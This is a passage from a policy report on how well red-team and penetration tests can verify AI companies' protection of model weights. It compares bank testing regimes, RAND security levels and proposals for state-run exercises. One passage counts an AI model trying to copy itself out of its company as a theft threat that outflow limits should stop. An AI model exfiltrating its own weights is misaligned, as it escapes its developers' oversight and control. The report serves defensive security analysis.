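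This work doesn't address many of the routes on RAND's list. Eighteen of the 38 involve people, suppliers, physical access or unusual methods such as eavesdropping. AI can help with part of the supplier problem by checking the code a company takes from others, but it can't determine whether an employee would give in to blackmail. If software becomes harder to break into, a state may put more effort into the other routes.

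Suppose a state has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding through a software flaw, a 30 per cent chance through an employee and a 20 per cent chance through a supplier, all independent of one another. If it tries all three, it has a 72 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If AI-assisted testing then cut the chance of success through software from 50 to 10 per cent, the state would still have about a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

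## Who decides how hard a test is, and are its findings fixed?

A company can get a clean test result by ordering an easier test instead of improving its defences. Usually the company hires the testers, tells them which systems they may attack and for how long, and owns the report. The testers would also like it to hire them again. This arrangement can weaken a test even when everybody is honest. A manager who fears that an old payment system might crash during a test may reasonably put it off limits, but old systems are often the easiest to break into.

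Some customers may manipulate the test to look better. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, the manual for the tests that British regulators require of important financial firms, makes testers responsible for telling the regulator if they suspect a firm of doing this. Its examples include leaving vulnerable systems out of the test, warning the security operations centre, altering the final report and pressing the testers for a good outcome.

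### When a clean result becomes the goal

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once officials use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A clean test result becomes a target once customers, insurers or officials accept it as proof of security.

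Suppose that 100 companies want a clean report and half of them have inadequate defences. If they all take a test with a sensitivity of 80 per cent, and adequate defences always pass, 60 companies get a clean report. Ten of those, or 17 per cent, have inadequate defences. Now suppose the weak companies choose a narrower test with a sensitivity of 20 per cent. Although nobody's security has changed, 90 companies now get a clean report, and 40 of them, or 44 per cent, have inadequate defences.

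Choosing which report to show has a similar effect. If each weak company commissions three independent tests at the original 80 per cent sensitivity, about 24 of the 50 will get at least one clean result. If those companies show only a clean report, about a third of all companies with clean reports will have inadequate defences. An outsider who sees a clean report therefore needs to know how many other tests the company commissioned, as well as how good this one was.

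A company can also prepare for the test without becoming much more secure. It can train its staff to recognise one team's habits, as the federal agency's defenders had learned to recognise their in-house red team. Or it can repair only the holes listed in the last report and not their causes, so the same testers find fewer next time.

### Compulsory tests in finance

Financial regulators have made the strongest public attempt to take some of these choices away from the company. British regulators have run the CBEST testing scheme since 2014. According to the web edition of the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, regulators can ask a firm to take a test as part of normal supervision or after an incident, and a firm can also volunteer.

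The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018 and let national authorities decide whether to adopt it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), better known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), then made this kind of testing compulsory for many large institutions. DORA has applied since January 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains the detailed rules, and TIBER-EU now serves as a manual for following them.

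The European duty covers banks that authorities class as systemically important, central securities depositories, clearing houses, and the largest trading venues and insurers. It also covers payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. An authority can exempt an institution whose importance or risks don't justify a test, and it can add others.

| | CBEST (UK) | Threat-led testing under DORA (EU) |
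|---|---|---|
| **Who must undergo a test** | Firms the regulators select | Large institutions that meet set criteria, unless exempt |
| **How often** | No fixed interval | At least every three years, unless the authority changes this |
| **Who supplies the threat intelligence** | An accredited outside company that the firm hires | An outside company that the firm hires |
| **Who decides the scope** | The regulator names the services, the firm proposes the systems, and they agree on the targets | The firm proposes the functions, and the authority approves |
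| **Length of the attack phase** | About 14 weeks including planning and review, with no fixed minimum | At least 12 weeks of active attack |
| **Verdict** | No pass or fail | No pass or fail, but an attestation that the test took place |
| **What happens to the findings** | The firm agrees a repair plan with the regulator, who usually follows it for six to 12 months or longer | The firm submits a repair plan within eight weeks of the authority accepting the test reports |

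In both systems, the threat intelligence company studies who might attack the firm and what they could learn about it, then proposes scenarios for the testers to act out. Under the EU rules, the firm picks at least three, and no more than one may be based on an imagined future threat instead of evidence about real attackers. The authority must approve the intelligence report and the testers' plan before the attack starts. As in other red-team exercises, the defenders aren't told about the test.

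The rules on scope make it harder to hide a weak system. An EU institution has to list all its critical or important functions and explain why any are left out of the test. Its management body approves the list before the authority does, so at least two bodies could notice an omission. In Britain the regulator starts by naming the business services it wants tested, but it depends on the firm to say which systems those services run on, and the firm can't list a system it has forgotten.

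British regulators can also ask for every draft of the report, which makes it riskier for a firm to have the final version toned down. At the end, the testers give their opinion of what they could have achieved with more time and resources. Without that opinion, a clean result would not show whether the team had run out of ideas or was a week from its target.

Testers who get stuck can ask for help, which EU law calls a "leg-up". Their report must list each leg-up so that readers can see which parts of the attack the testers managed unaided. In some of CISA's tests, warning an organisation about a serious weakness made detection harder to measure. CBEST partly addresses this problem. If the intelligence company finds such a weakness before the attack, the firm may fix it at once, and the testers can later act as though it were still there.

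The firm still chooses and hires the testers in both systems, so they still have a reason to please it. British regulators now strongly encourage firms to change testers between CBESTs, and warn in the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), their latest review of test findings, that they will look more closely at firms that don't. They say changing testers brings a variety of methods and makes firms less dependent on one supplier. Testers who expect to lose a customer anyway also have less reason to go easy on it, though they may worry about their reputation with the next one.

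The EU's DORA rules let some institutions use their own staff as testers, with the authority's approval, as long as they hire outsiders for every third test. At the minimum frequency, tests by outsiders could be nine years apart. Significant banks that the ECB supervises directly don't have this option.

#### A certificate without a verdict

The EU attestation records when the test took place, which functions it covered, how long the attack lasted and whether the institution used its own testers. It doesn't have to record whether the testers reached their targets. A bank that lost control of its payment system to the testers in the first week could therefore receive much the same attestation as a bank whose defenders stopped every attack.

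A bank can't lose its attestation merely because the testers succeed. This follows from what the regulators want. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) presents the test as a way for an institution to learn its strengths and weaknesses, and a bank that could fail would have more reason to make the test easy. The ECB does enforce the procedure. Under its *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), it can end a test that breaks the rules and order a new one, or refuse the attestation.

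The drawback is that outsiders can mistake the attestation for proof of security. Banks also still have a target, completing the procedure correctly, which they can meet without becoming more secure.

Whoever has to act on a bad result needs to see it, however, and the two systems differ slightly in when they involve supervisors. The Commission strongly encourages authorities to keep the officials who oversee a test from supervising the same institution during it, though supervisors receive the findings later. CBEST teams include supervisors from the start, and the supervisors use the results to assess the firm's security. The British arrangement probably makes it easier to insist on repairs, while the European one may make firms more willing to let testers try attacks that could embarrass them.

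### Do the same weaknesses come back?

A good report can fail to improve security, as the federal agency's slow patching showed. In finance, the best public evidence on whether firms fix what testers find comes from the British regulators' reviews, which combine recent test results without naming firms.

The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST Thematic* already described weaknesses in corporate networks as "a recurring issue". The Bank's *2024 CBEST Thematic* and its 2025 review, which was last updated in January 2026, list much the same weaknesses.

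| Common weakness | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks without enough internal barriers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accounts with more access than they need | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Passwords left where other people can find them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Useful details given away in job descriptions or on social media | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Systems without the latest security updates | – | Yes | Yes |
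| Failure to detect data leaving the network | – | Yes | Yes |
| Missing logs, or logs kept too briefly | Yes | – | – |

A dash means that the regulators didn't list the weakness among their main findings, so some firms may still have had it. The failure to detect outgoing data matters most for unnoticed theft. The firms are large, closely supervised and have a strong interest in stopping theft, but in two successive reviews the regulators found that some were poor at noticing it.

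The 2025 review covers 13 tests, in which the regulators counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. The review doesn't give the number of tactics that failed, so readers can't work out a success rate or tell whether 36 is better or worse than before.

The three reviews can't show that firms fail to act on their reports, because each review describes the firms tested in that cycle, and most of those were probably different from one year to the next. A weakness could appear in all three reviews even if every firm that had it made repairs, because the next group of firms had it too.

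Even comparing two tests of the same firm can be misleading. Suppose a bank has 100 weaknesses, its testers find 30 and it repairs all 30. Over the next three years, new software, staff and suppliers bring 30 more. The next team, equally good at finding weaknesses, again faces 100 and finds about 30. The two reports would look alike although the bank had acted on every finding. To tell this bank from one that had ignored its report, someone would have to check whether the second team found any of the original 30.

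The categories are also very broad. A bank with 50,000 employees will probably always have somebody who keeps a password in a spreadsheet, so "passwords left where other people can find them" may never disappear from the list. It would be more useful to report how many such passwords testers found, or how far into the bank's systems each one got them.

The regulators think firms often fix a flaw without fixing its cause. In the 2025 review, they blame recurring problems on underlying weaknesses that quick fixes can leave in place, such as poor records of equipment and weak control over accounts. They also advise firms to check that a repair works, which suggests that not all of them do. If this is right, firms do act on the test results, but too narrowly. For example, a firm might remove one exposed password, which takes minutes, without changing how thousands of people and programs store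 passwords, which may take years.

Recurrence does show that publishing the findings hasn't been enough. The regulators write these reviews partly for firms that haven't been tested recently, so any firm awaiting a test could read what the testers were likely to find. If firms were preparing mainly to look good, they would likely have fixed these weaknesses among the first. The weaknesses remain, which suggests that many are hard or expensive to fix, or that firms don't think the risk justifies the cost of fixing them.

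Firms' scores for their own work have improved faster. CBEST assesses how well firms gather and use intelligence about attackers. Firms score themselves, then an outside company challenges the scores. In the 2024 review, planning and day-to-day operations scored lowest. A year later, firms scored above their targets in every area, and most rated operations as their strongest. The improvement may be real, although different firms took part each year. But the test attacks in the later review, which give firms less chance to describe themselves favourably, found familiar weaknesses.

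The regulators could largely establish whether firms fix the findings. They follow each firm's repair plan, and the firm must confirm when each repair is complete. From these records they could publish the share of repairs finished on time and, for firms tested more than once, the share of old findings that testers found again. The reviews from 2023 to 2025 contain neither figure.

The EU system could eventually provide better evidence, because most institutions should undergo a test at least every three years. An institution tested only that often spends about 8 per cent of its time under attack by testers. For each finding, the repair plan must give the cause, the person or department responsible, an expected completion date and the risk of doing nothing. But the Commission's rules set no common deadline for repairs and don't require testers to try the same route again, so a failed repair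 may go unnoticed until the next test.

### What would carry over to a handful of AI companies?

A company could follow much of the procedure without a bank regulator. The ECB designed TIBER-EU for companies of any type or size, inside or outside finance. An AI company could keep the test secret from its defenders, explain in writing why it excluded a system, give the testers at least 12 weeks and have them list all the help they received. Its board could insist on seeing the drafts.

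A company can't, on its own, reproduce an outsider's power to reject the scope it chose for a test, order another test or keep asking about repairs. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that AI developers usually give outside assessors access to confidential information under individual contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. The developers can strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether it is published. They therefore have most of the choices that financial regulators have tried to restrict.

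Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards for audits of AI companies, which would cover the security of their models as well as other risks. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms that stop a company from shopping around for a favourable auditor. A separate body would check the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. They also propose new ways of paying auditors, such as a common fund that companies pay into and someone else uses to choose and hire the testers. That would address the incentive created when companies choose and pay their own testers, the one incentive that CBEST and the EU rules leave largely alone.

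A shortage of testers would make all this harder. Happe and Cito describe a "chronic lack" of skilled people even for ordinary security testing, and far fewer will have worked on the computing systems of a leading AI company. The EU rules normally require outside testers to supply at least five references from earlier work. If those references had to come from similar companies, almost nobody could meet the requirement in a field with five possible customers.

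Having few customers would also put more pressure on the testers. A testing firm with 100 equally valuable clients loses 1 per cent of its income if one leaves, while a firm with five loses 20 per cent. Changing testers regularly wouldn't help much if only two or three teams were qualified, since each would soon be back.

Publishing combined results would be difficult too. British regulators can describe 13 tests without revealing which bank had which weakness. If five AI companies were each tested every three years, there would be fewer than two tests a year, and readers could easily guess which company a review was about. A regulator would have to wait several years to publish, publish very little, or accept that readers would identify the companies.

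Testers would also have to imagine more of the scenarios themselves. Banks have a long history of known attacks, so their tests can sensibly concentrate on what real attackers have done, but the public record of stolen AI models is too short for that. Testers could borrow from known state operations against other industries, but the EU limit of one speculative scenario would probably still be too strict if a company picked only three scenarios.

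A three-year interval also suits a bank better than an AI company, whose models and computing systems can change completely in that time. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend combining occasional thorough assessments with continuous monitoring and extra reviews after major changes such as a new model or a serious incident.

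Because there are so few companies, a small public office could manage the testing if it had the legal power and could find enough good testers. Testing five of them every year would take fewer tests than the 13 in Britain's 2025 review, and in the EU's experience each test needs at least two officials to oversee it.

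## How well could such tests check the protection of model weights?

RAND's 2024 report lists tests for each of its five security levels (SL1 to SL5), which can help an AI company's board or a public office decide what tests to order. The lists are cumulative, so a company aiming for SL4 also needs everything listed for SL1 to SL3.

| Level | Staged attacks and reviews | Searches for intruders |
|---|---|---|
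| SL1 | Internal reviews | – |
| SL2 | A review and penetration test by an accredited outside organisation before the company treats the system as secure; phishing drills; a programme for outsiders to report flaws | – |
| SL3 | Continuous penetration testing, including of buildings; red-team exercises by an elite, well-funded outside team with access to the design, the code and employee accounts | Frequent compromise assessments; checks of software against a clean master copy; sweeps of the premises for intruders and unauthorised devices |
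| SL4 | Continuing research into attacks on the systems that give access to the weights; red-team tests of the building that holds them; outside testers with a record of dealing with foreign intelligence services; authorised attempts to get data out | Continuous compromise assessment of every device with access |
| SL5 | A dedicated team looking for zero-days and other crucial flaws | Frequent, meticulous inspections of every device in the isolated network for signs of tampering, such as bugs, drill holes or replaced cables |

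The tests change most between SL2 and SL3. An SL2 review leaves out disloyal employees, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. At SL3 the testers get employee accounts, and can also get any other access or information that would let them test more of the system. RAND suggests looking for testers with experience at places such as Google's Project Zero, which hunts for zero-days.

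RAND's lists leave a lot open, including what counts as "substantial funding" or "frequent". This is reasonable because RAND offers the levels as rough benchmarks, not as a standard, but a company could hire a good team for two weeks and claim to have done the testing listed under SL3.

The tests also scale up much less from level to level than the attackers do. An OC5 operation can have a hundred times as many people as an OC3 operation and a thousand times the budget. Yet SL4 requires only more experienced testers, not an exercise on the scale of an OC4 operation, and SL5 adds no new exercise by outsiders. Most of the extra protection at the top levels is supposed to come from better defences, such as complete isolation of the network that holds the weights.

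Some of those defences would make tests and searches more informative. At SL4, monitoring logs go to hardware where nobody can edit them, so an intruder couldn't delete entries as Volt Typhoon did. All communication with the protected systems has to match a short list of understood uses, which gives analysts the record of normal behaviour that CISA's hunters lacked in 2025. RAND also wants companies to shrink the exposed part of the system until people can check all of it, often by hand. Testers are less likely to miss a flaw in a smaller system. Critics of tiger teams wanted a similar "security kernel" in the 1970s.

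From SL3 upwards, RAND also asks for independent security layers, each of which should protect the weights even if all the others fail. SL3 needs two, SL4 four and SL5 eight. Testers attack each layer separately, and the whole system fails if they beat any layer.

Under this rule, failed attacks on separate layers can support a lower limit on the chance of theft than failed attacks on the whole system. Ten failed attacks on a whole system are compatible with a success rate of up to 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If ten attacks fail against each of two independent layers, the limit on the chance of getting through both is 26 per cent of 26 per cent, or about 7 per cent. For four layers it is about half a per cent, although confidence in that limit may be as low as 81 per cent because all four layers' limits have to hold. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that one administrator or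 one supplier's product could open all four layers, the chance of theft is at least 5 per cent, however well each layer did in its own test.

### Which routes to the weights can testers try?

RAND sorts its 38 routes to the weights into nine categories. It doesn't rate the routes by how easily testers could try them, but the limits on testing described earlier suggest roughly which are easier to test.

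| Category (number of routes) | Open to realistic testing | Open only to simulation | Hardly testable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Flaws that are already public | Zero-days the testers don't have | – |
| Compromising passwords and accounts (4) | All four routes | – | – |
| Undermining access control (4) | Flaws in code or encryption | Deliberate backdoors, stolen secret keys | – |
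| Bypassing the main defences (3) | All three routes | – | – |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Flaws in AI software, attacks through a model's inputs and outputs | Sabotaged AI components | – |
| Unusual access to data or networks (3) | Known kinds of signal leak | A device already inside an isolated network | Methods only states know |
| Physical access (7) | Getting into buildings | Armed break-in | Military takeover |
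| Suppliers (3) | Suppliers that consent | Control of one supplier's product | Suppliers that don't consent |
| People (5) | – | An employee's access | Whether anyone would cooperate |

Testers can realistically try most of the 20 routes in the first five categories. The routes that bypass the main defences, such as badly configured systems and forgotten copies of the weights, are especially worth testing. One forgotten copy on a poorly protected server could make every other defence irrelevant. The company can search for such copies systematically instead of waiting for testers to find one.

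Testers can carry out AI-specific attacks, but the results are hard to interpret. In model distillation, for example, an attacker trains a new model on many of another model's answers. Testers can try this on the real service because it needs only the access that any customer has. If they fail, they may just have collected too few answers. RAND's experts agreed that nobody knew how feasible the AI-specific attacks were or would become.

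Attacks through people are the hardest to test, and for a top state they may be among the most likely to work. RAND asked experts to score each route's chance of success against an average technology company with only basic security. For OC5 attackers, all five routes through people got the highest score, a chance above 80 per cent. Bribery and extortion scored 60 to 80 per cent even for OC3 attackers. Success means getting closer to the weights, not necessarily stealing them, and better security would lower the figures.

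A company can't safely find out how many of its employees would take a bribe, but it can limit what any one of them could do. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows no more than 20 people to copy the weights, and requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve every copy. Suppose each of the 20 has a 1 per cent chance of cooperating with a state, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would cooperate is about 18 per cent, but the chance that at least two would is under 2 per cent. Testers can use one employee's account to check whether that person could make a copy alone, and they don't need to know how likely anyone is to take a bribe. They should also check whether an outsider who takes over two accounts can pose as two people.

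### Testing the way out

The protection of model weights is easier to test than that of many secrets, because a company can keep the weights in a few places and a thief has to move a very large file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast weights with the research know-how behind a model, which is spread across documents, conversations and people's memories. Someone could give away a valuable idea in a short phone call. A company that protects its weights in every test may still lose the knowledge a rival needs to build a similar model. To protect know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose dividing the research into compartments and, at their equivalent of SL4, running a separate red-team exercise on each.

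The size of the weights gives little protection if large transfers go unnoticed. CISA's red team once sent 8 gigabytes through a federal agency's network in an afternoon without setting off an alarm. At 8 gigabytes a day, a thief could copy a one-terabyte model in 125 days, which is about the median time before detection in Mandiant's espionage cases.

A physical limit on outgoing data doesn't depend on anyone noticing the theft. For SL4, RAND suggests using hardware, such as cables with limited capacity, to keep the data leaving in a year to no more than about 5 per cent of the weights' size. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also relies on such a limit, which is meant to work "even if attempts go undetected". The standard is a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and it would keep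 the weights in isolated "Weight Enclaves".

A limit on how fast data can leave is one defence that testers can check without being as capable as a state. A cable's maximum data rate is the same for a spy as for a tester, so testers can measure it. It is harder to make sure that the data has no other way out.

RAND's SL4 benchmark tests the protection of model weights in two ways. In one test, software inside the protected systems keeps trying to contact the internet. In the other, people start from the server that holds the weights and look for ways to get data out. The automatic test runs all the time, so it could catch an opening that exists for only one week a year, but it tries only the routes its writers thought of. Human testers can be more inventive, but they can't work continuously. Both tests apply whether the thief is a foreign spy, an employee, or an AI model trying to copy itself,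 which Thiergart and colleagues also count as a threat.

A limit on outgoing data can work as designed and still be too high. At SL5, RAND allows up to 50 gigabytes a month to leave the isolated network, with several people approving each removal. If a thief could misuse the whole allowance, copying a one-terabyte model would take 20 months. A thief might need to copy less, because a model still works fairly well when its numbers are stored less precisely, and part of a model may be enough for some dangerous uses. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size, which would take two months to copy. Thiergart and colleagues leave the right limit as an open question.

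Limits on output also cause trouble for researchers and customers who legitimately need data from the model. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this, with some thinking such limits extremely useful and not very disruptive and others thinking them ineffective and very harmful to normal work. A company that finds its limit inconvenient may be tempted to raise it or make exceptions, so the measurement needs repeating.

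Companies can also set traps. RAND suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has reason to use, with an alarm that goes off if anyone opens the file. False alarms should be rare. But many experts think these decoys don't work, and a silent alarm may only mean that the thief knew where the real weights were.

### What gets in the testers' way

An AI company can't lock its weights away, because it needs them to run the model. RAND distinguishes five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the company's own use of the model, public access over the internet, and use by another organisation on its own computers. Finding no problems in one setting is little evidence that the weights are secure in the others. The company needs the other organisation's permission to test the last setting.

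In *AI Integrity*, a report about secret tampering with AI models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) warn that a test attack on a real training run could ruin the model and waste millions of dollars of computing. They recommend that testers who try to corrupt models use replicas instead, though they aren't sure replicas are realistic enough. Testing for theft on live systems is probably less risky, because copying a file doesn't damage the original. A replica also lacks the leftover accounts, hurried exceptions to security rules and forgotten copies that build up in a system people use every day, and these often let a thief in.

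The system also keeps changing, and its code is too long for anyone to read in full. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for an American programme to protect AI systems, that leading AI companies' code can run to billions of lines. AI tools can help testers read it, and the continuous testing that RAND recommends from SL3 helps them keep up with changes, but a new model or data centre can still make last month's result out of date.

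Few people have all the skills this work requires. Banerjee and Aarne write that ordinary red teams are good at breaking into networks but typically know little about attacking AI models, while specialists in attacking models may never have worked the way a state's spies do. They suggest splitting the job between two teams, with the second starting from the access the first might have gained. But then nobody tests the steps that need both kinds of knowledge. For example, a network expert may take over a server without realising that a program on it can read the weights.

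The strictest security measures can also keep testers out. At SL4, RAND says that outsiders should never have access to the weights or the protected systems around them. Read literally, this would require the company's own staff to run any test that starts inside those systems, and they may find it harder to report that a colleague's work has failed. Thiergart and colleagues' draft requires a constant escort in the most protected areas for anyone without the highest clearance, and an escorted tester can't imitate an intruder very well.

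These rules make sense because an elite team with access to the design and the code would learn more about how to steal the weights than almost anyone else, and its notes would be extremely useful to a spy. A testing firm that keeps such notes on several AI companies becomes an attractive target, so its security has to be about as good as theirs.

### Who could play the part of a top state?

Even a company that solved all these problems would have trouble hiring a team as capable as a top state's hackers. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. They write that companies can generally buy tests that imitate OC3 attackers and some OC4 attackers, though often at a high price. No commercial service can fully simulate OC5 attackers.

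They propose a detailed specification for elite red-team exercises, with different requirements for each class of attacker. It would set the person-years of expert work the company must pay for, the size of the team, the time it has and the aggressive methods it may use. They warn that vague guidance lets a company underfund the exercise, restrict the testers too tightly and still claim to comply. To simulate an OC5 attacker, the testers would get employee credentials, a foothold of the kind a zero-day might provide, physical access to buildings and full knowledge of the system. This is a thorough version of assumed breach, and like other versions it can't reproduce advantages that nobody knows attackers have.

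Gekker and colleagues also go further than RAND on what happens after the test, and their proposal is stricter about repairs than the bank regulators' schemes. As an example, they suggest two weeks to repair urgent weaknesses and four for other important ones, then a new test to check that each repair works. The specification would define when a company has to redesign part of its system instead of patching it, and what to do about weaknesses that testers noticed but couldn't exploit. It would also reward teams for finding more weaknesses.

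The experts ranked this specification second for cost-effectiveness of the projects they considered, but it didn't make their top ten for importance. They apparently saw it as a cheap improvement rather than a solution.

Some of the people making these proposals could profit from them. Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, a company that sells red-team exercises and security assessments to AI companies and governments. Lahav and Omer Nevo co-founded it and own shares. Gekker and colleagues disclose these ties and say that the recommendations, including the one on red-teaming, could expand Irregular's market. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. RAND had independent reviewers check whether the methods or conclusions favoured the company.

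The claim that no commercial service can fully imitate OC5 is more believable because it covers Irregular's own service, but it is also the main argument for a new and more expensive kind of test. The recommendations come from fewer independent sources than they seem to. Lahav was an author of RAND's 2024 report, and that report's first author, Sella Nevo, is an author of *AI Security Priorities* and wrote the proposal for an American security programme.

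That proposal would have people who carry out state operations run the tests. Nevo wants the National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to lead "live-fire" exercises every quarter against strategically important AI systems. They would use zero-days, physical intrusion and other methods that commercial testers can't replicate, and companies would have to fix critical findings quickly. Banerjee and Aarne cite Eligible Receiver 97 as a precedent and would start more slowly, with one or two volunteer companies.

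| | Gekker and colleagues | Nevo | Banerjee and Aarne |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aim of the attack** | Stealing weights or know-how, sabotage | Stealing, altering or sabotaging AI systems | Secretly altering a model |
| **Testers** | Elite firms approved in advance | NSA, Cyber Command and CIA | Intelligence agencies for computer systems, specialist firms for models |
| **Zero-days** | Simulated by giving access | Real ones | Not specified |
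| **Frequency** | Not specified | Quarterly | Periodic |
| **Who takes part** | Not specified | Strategically important systems | Volunteers at first, perhaps compulsory for some from the third year |
| **Repairs** | Deadlines and retests | Rapid repair of critical findings | Not specified |
| **Who sees the results** | Outside oversight where the stakes are highest | Not specified | Results classified, general lessons shared |

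Government testers would fill some of the gaps that commercial testers leave, but probably not all. An agency that uses a secret software flaw in a test may lose the use of it, because competent defenders could record the attack, and repairing the flaw properly would mean telling the software's maker. Agencies would therefore have reason to save their best tools for real operations, and a company that stopped a test attack wouldn't know what the agency had held back. Agencies also couldn't legally blackmail an employee as part of a test.

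The cost of testing several companies regularly would also be a problem. Suppose the agencies tested five companies four times a year. Twenty exercises at the OC4 ceiling of $10 million each would cost $200 million, about 5 per cent of what the US Defense Department budgeted for cyber operations in 2020. Twenty at the OC5 ceiling of $1 billion each would cost $20 billion, more than five times that budget. Reusing tools the agencies already own would reduce the cost, but a quarterly exercise would probably still resemble a state's routine operations more than its top-priority ones.

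A company might also hesitate to show its government exactly how to take its most valuable asset. RAND notes that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic organisations. Classifying the results may be sensible, but the public would then learn only that a test had taken place, much as with the attestations that European banks receive. An independent body with access to the results could at least confirm that companies had fixed the weaknesses that the tests found.

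### Evidence that doesn't come from attacks

Thiergart and colleagues' March 2026 draft standard for the highest level of security contains no separate requirement for penetration tests or red-team exercises, probably because of its scope. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and computer chips, and leaves most other requirements to existing standards and later versions. It does require tests of whether data can get out, but lets each organisation decide how often to run them.

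Most of its evidence comes from checking components and how they were built. AI chips must use cryptography to prove which chip they are and which software they started up with, and they may run only approved code. Companies must inspect important hardware for tampering, using methods such as X-rays. Before accepting a delivery of AI chips, they test a sample to see whether the security features work.

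Testing a sample of chips is a good way to find faults that affect every chip, but a poor way to find a few chips that a spy has altered. Suppose a company buys 100,000 chips and examines 300 at random. If 1 per cent have the same problem, the sample has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If a spy has altered only ten, the chance is about 3 per cent, and the inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a backdoor added during manufacturing could get around every other defence, so a few altered chips might be enough to expose the weights.

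Checks like these still have an advantage over red-team exercises, because they can show that a particular protection works as designed without depending on how inventive the testers are. People who try to break in are better placed to judge whether the protections are enough together. For example, the draft says that several operations that are harmless individually might leak data when combined, and that current chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

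The draft's weakest evidence concerns buildings. The draft adapts the US government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, but the company's own security chief or a site security manager certifies that the building complies. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government approval. Self-certification has the same problem as tests that companies order and judge themselves, and here the problem arises at the level where a mistake would matter most.

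### What a pass would mean if nobody can stop a top state

Passing a test would do little to resolve the disagreement among the experts RAND consulted. Their views ranged from optimism about the SL3 measures to the belief that nothing could seriously obstruct an OC5 operation.

Suppose an optimist thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a company's defences are inadequate against OC5, and a sceptic thinks the chance is 99 per cent. Both accept that an excellent exercise would expose inadequate defences half the time, and that adequate defences would always pass. After a clean result, the optimist's estimate falls to 11 per cent and the sceptic's to 98 per cent, so they disagree slightly more than before. The sceptic can reasonably say that the testers weren't good enough. That would be a natural explanation today, since Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of the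 most advanced AI and defend it against a determined top state.

Experts' backgrounds may affect which tests they order. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked about protecting research know-how, some specialists in ordinary computer security doubted that expensive physical measures, such as shielding rooms to stop signals leaking out, were worth it. Most of those who had worked in intelligence thought these measures essential against states. If a company chooses testers only from the computer security specialists, they may never try the attacks that worry the intelligence experts, and a clean report will seem to show that those attacks weren't a problem.

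A test that a company fails could settle more. If a team with OC3 resources and no head start reached the weights of a company that had carried out all the SL3 measures, that would show the extreme optimists are wrong. The extreme sceptics are much harder to refute, because the best evidence against them would be a determined OC5 operation that failed, and a state would have no reason to announce its failure. A government exercise on nearly that scale could provide evidence almost as good, if somebody published the result.

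## What have AI companies made public about tests of their own security?

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for models that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's 2025 report on activating these protections describes how they are meant to stop thieves including criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and "basic insiders". The report excludes more sophisticated insiders, insiders working for a state, and state attackers, except state-sponsored groups that attack many targets without singling out Anthropic. The attackers covered roughly match RAND's OC3 category, minus the most capable insiders, so even a perfect test of ASL-3 wouldn't show whether a determined state could steal the model weights.

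Anthropic says that red-team exercises helped it find oversights in its defences, and that outside auditors made "important suggestions" about an early design. It also hires penetration testers and pays outsiders who report flaws. But Anthropic doesn't say in the report who the testers were, how long they had, which systems were off limits, whether they reached the weights or whether anyone noticed them. An outsider who knows only that such tests took place can conclude little more than that the company probably takes security more seriously than one that doesn't order them.

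The report's admissions are more informative. Anthropic had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights, but it called the limits preliminary and expected them to make undetected theft very difficult only "over time". It also planned to reduce the number of exceptions and bypasses to its controls, which implies that some existed. The report also lists several security certificates, which involve audits of a company's controls and procedures rather than attempts by a skilled team to steal a model.

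A company can also be wrong about its own safeguards. The same 2025 report describes software that blocks dangerous answers about weapons as they are being written. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, that software did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The gap did not involve theft, and Anthropic itself disclosed it. But for eleven months, anyone relying on the public description would have thought the safeguard covered more than it did. A tester with a contractor's account could probably have found the gap quickly.

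Anthropic's later reports contain little about protecting weights, at least in the passages devoted to it. In the February 2026 risk report, the passage on weight security shares a page with two other topics. In the August *Risk Report* (2026), it takes up less than a page of an appendix on monitoring the use of Anthropic's models inside the company. Passages this short can list protections, but they have no room for the scope, methods and results of a serious test.

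### What the other companies say they are aiming for

The other five companies also published safety frameworks in 2025. In its framework, Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels to recommend how well models should be protected, with more protection for more dangerous models. xAI aims to stop a motivated attacker who doesn't work for a state. Microsoft has a similar aim for high-risk models, and specifically mentions cybercrime groups and insiders. Meta promises to restrict access to high-risk models and protect them against hacking, but doesn't specify a class of attacker.

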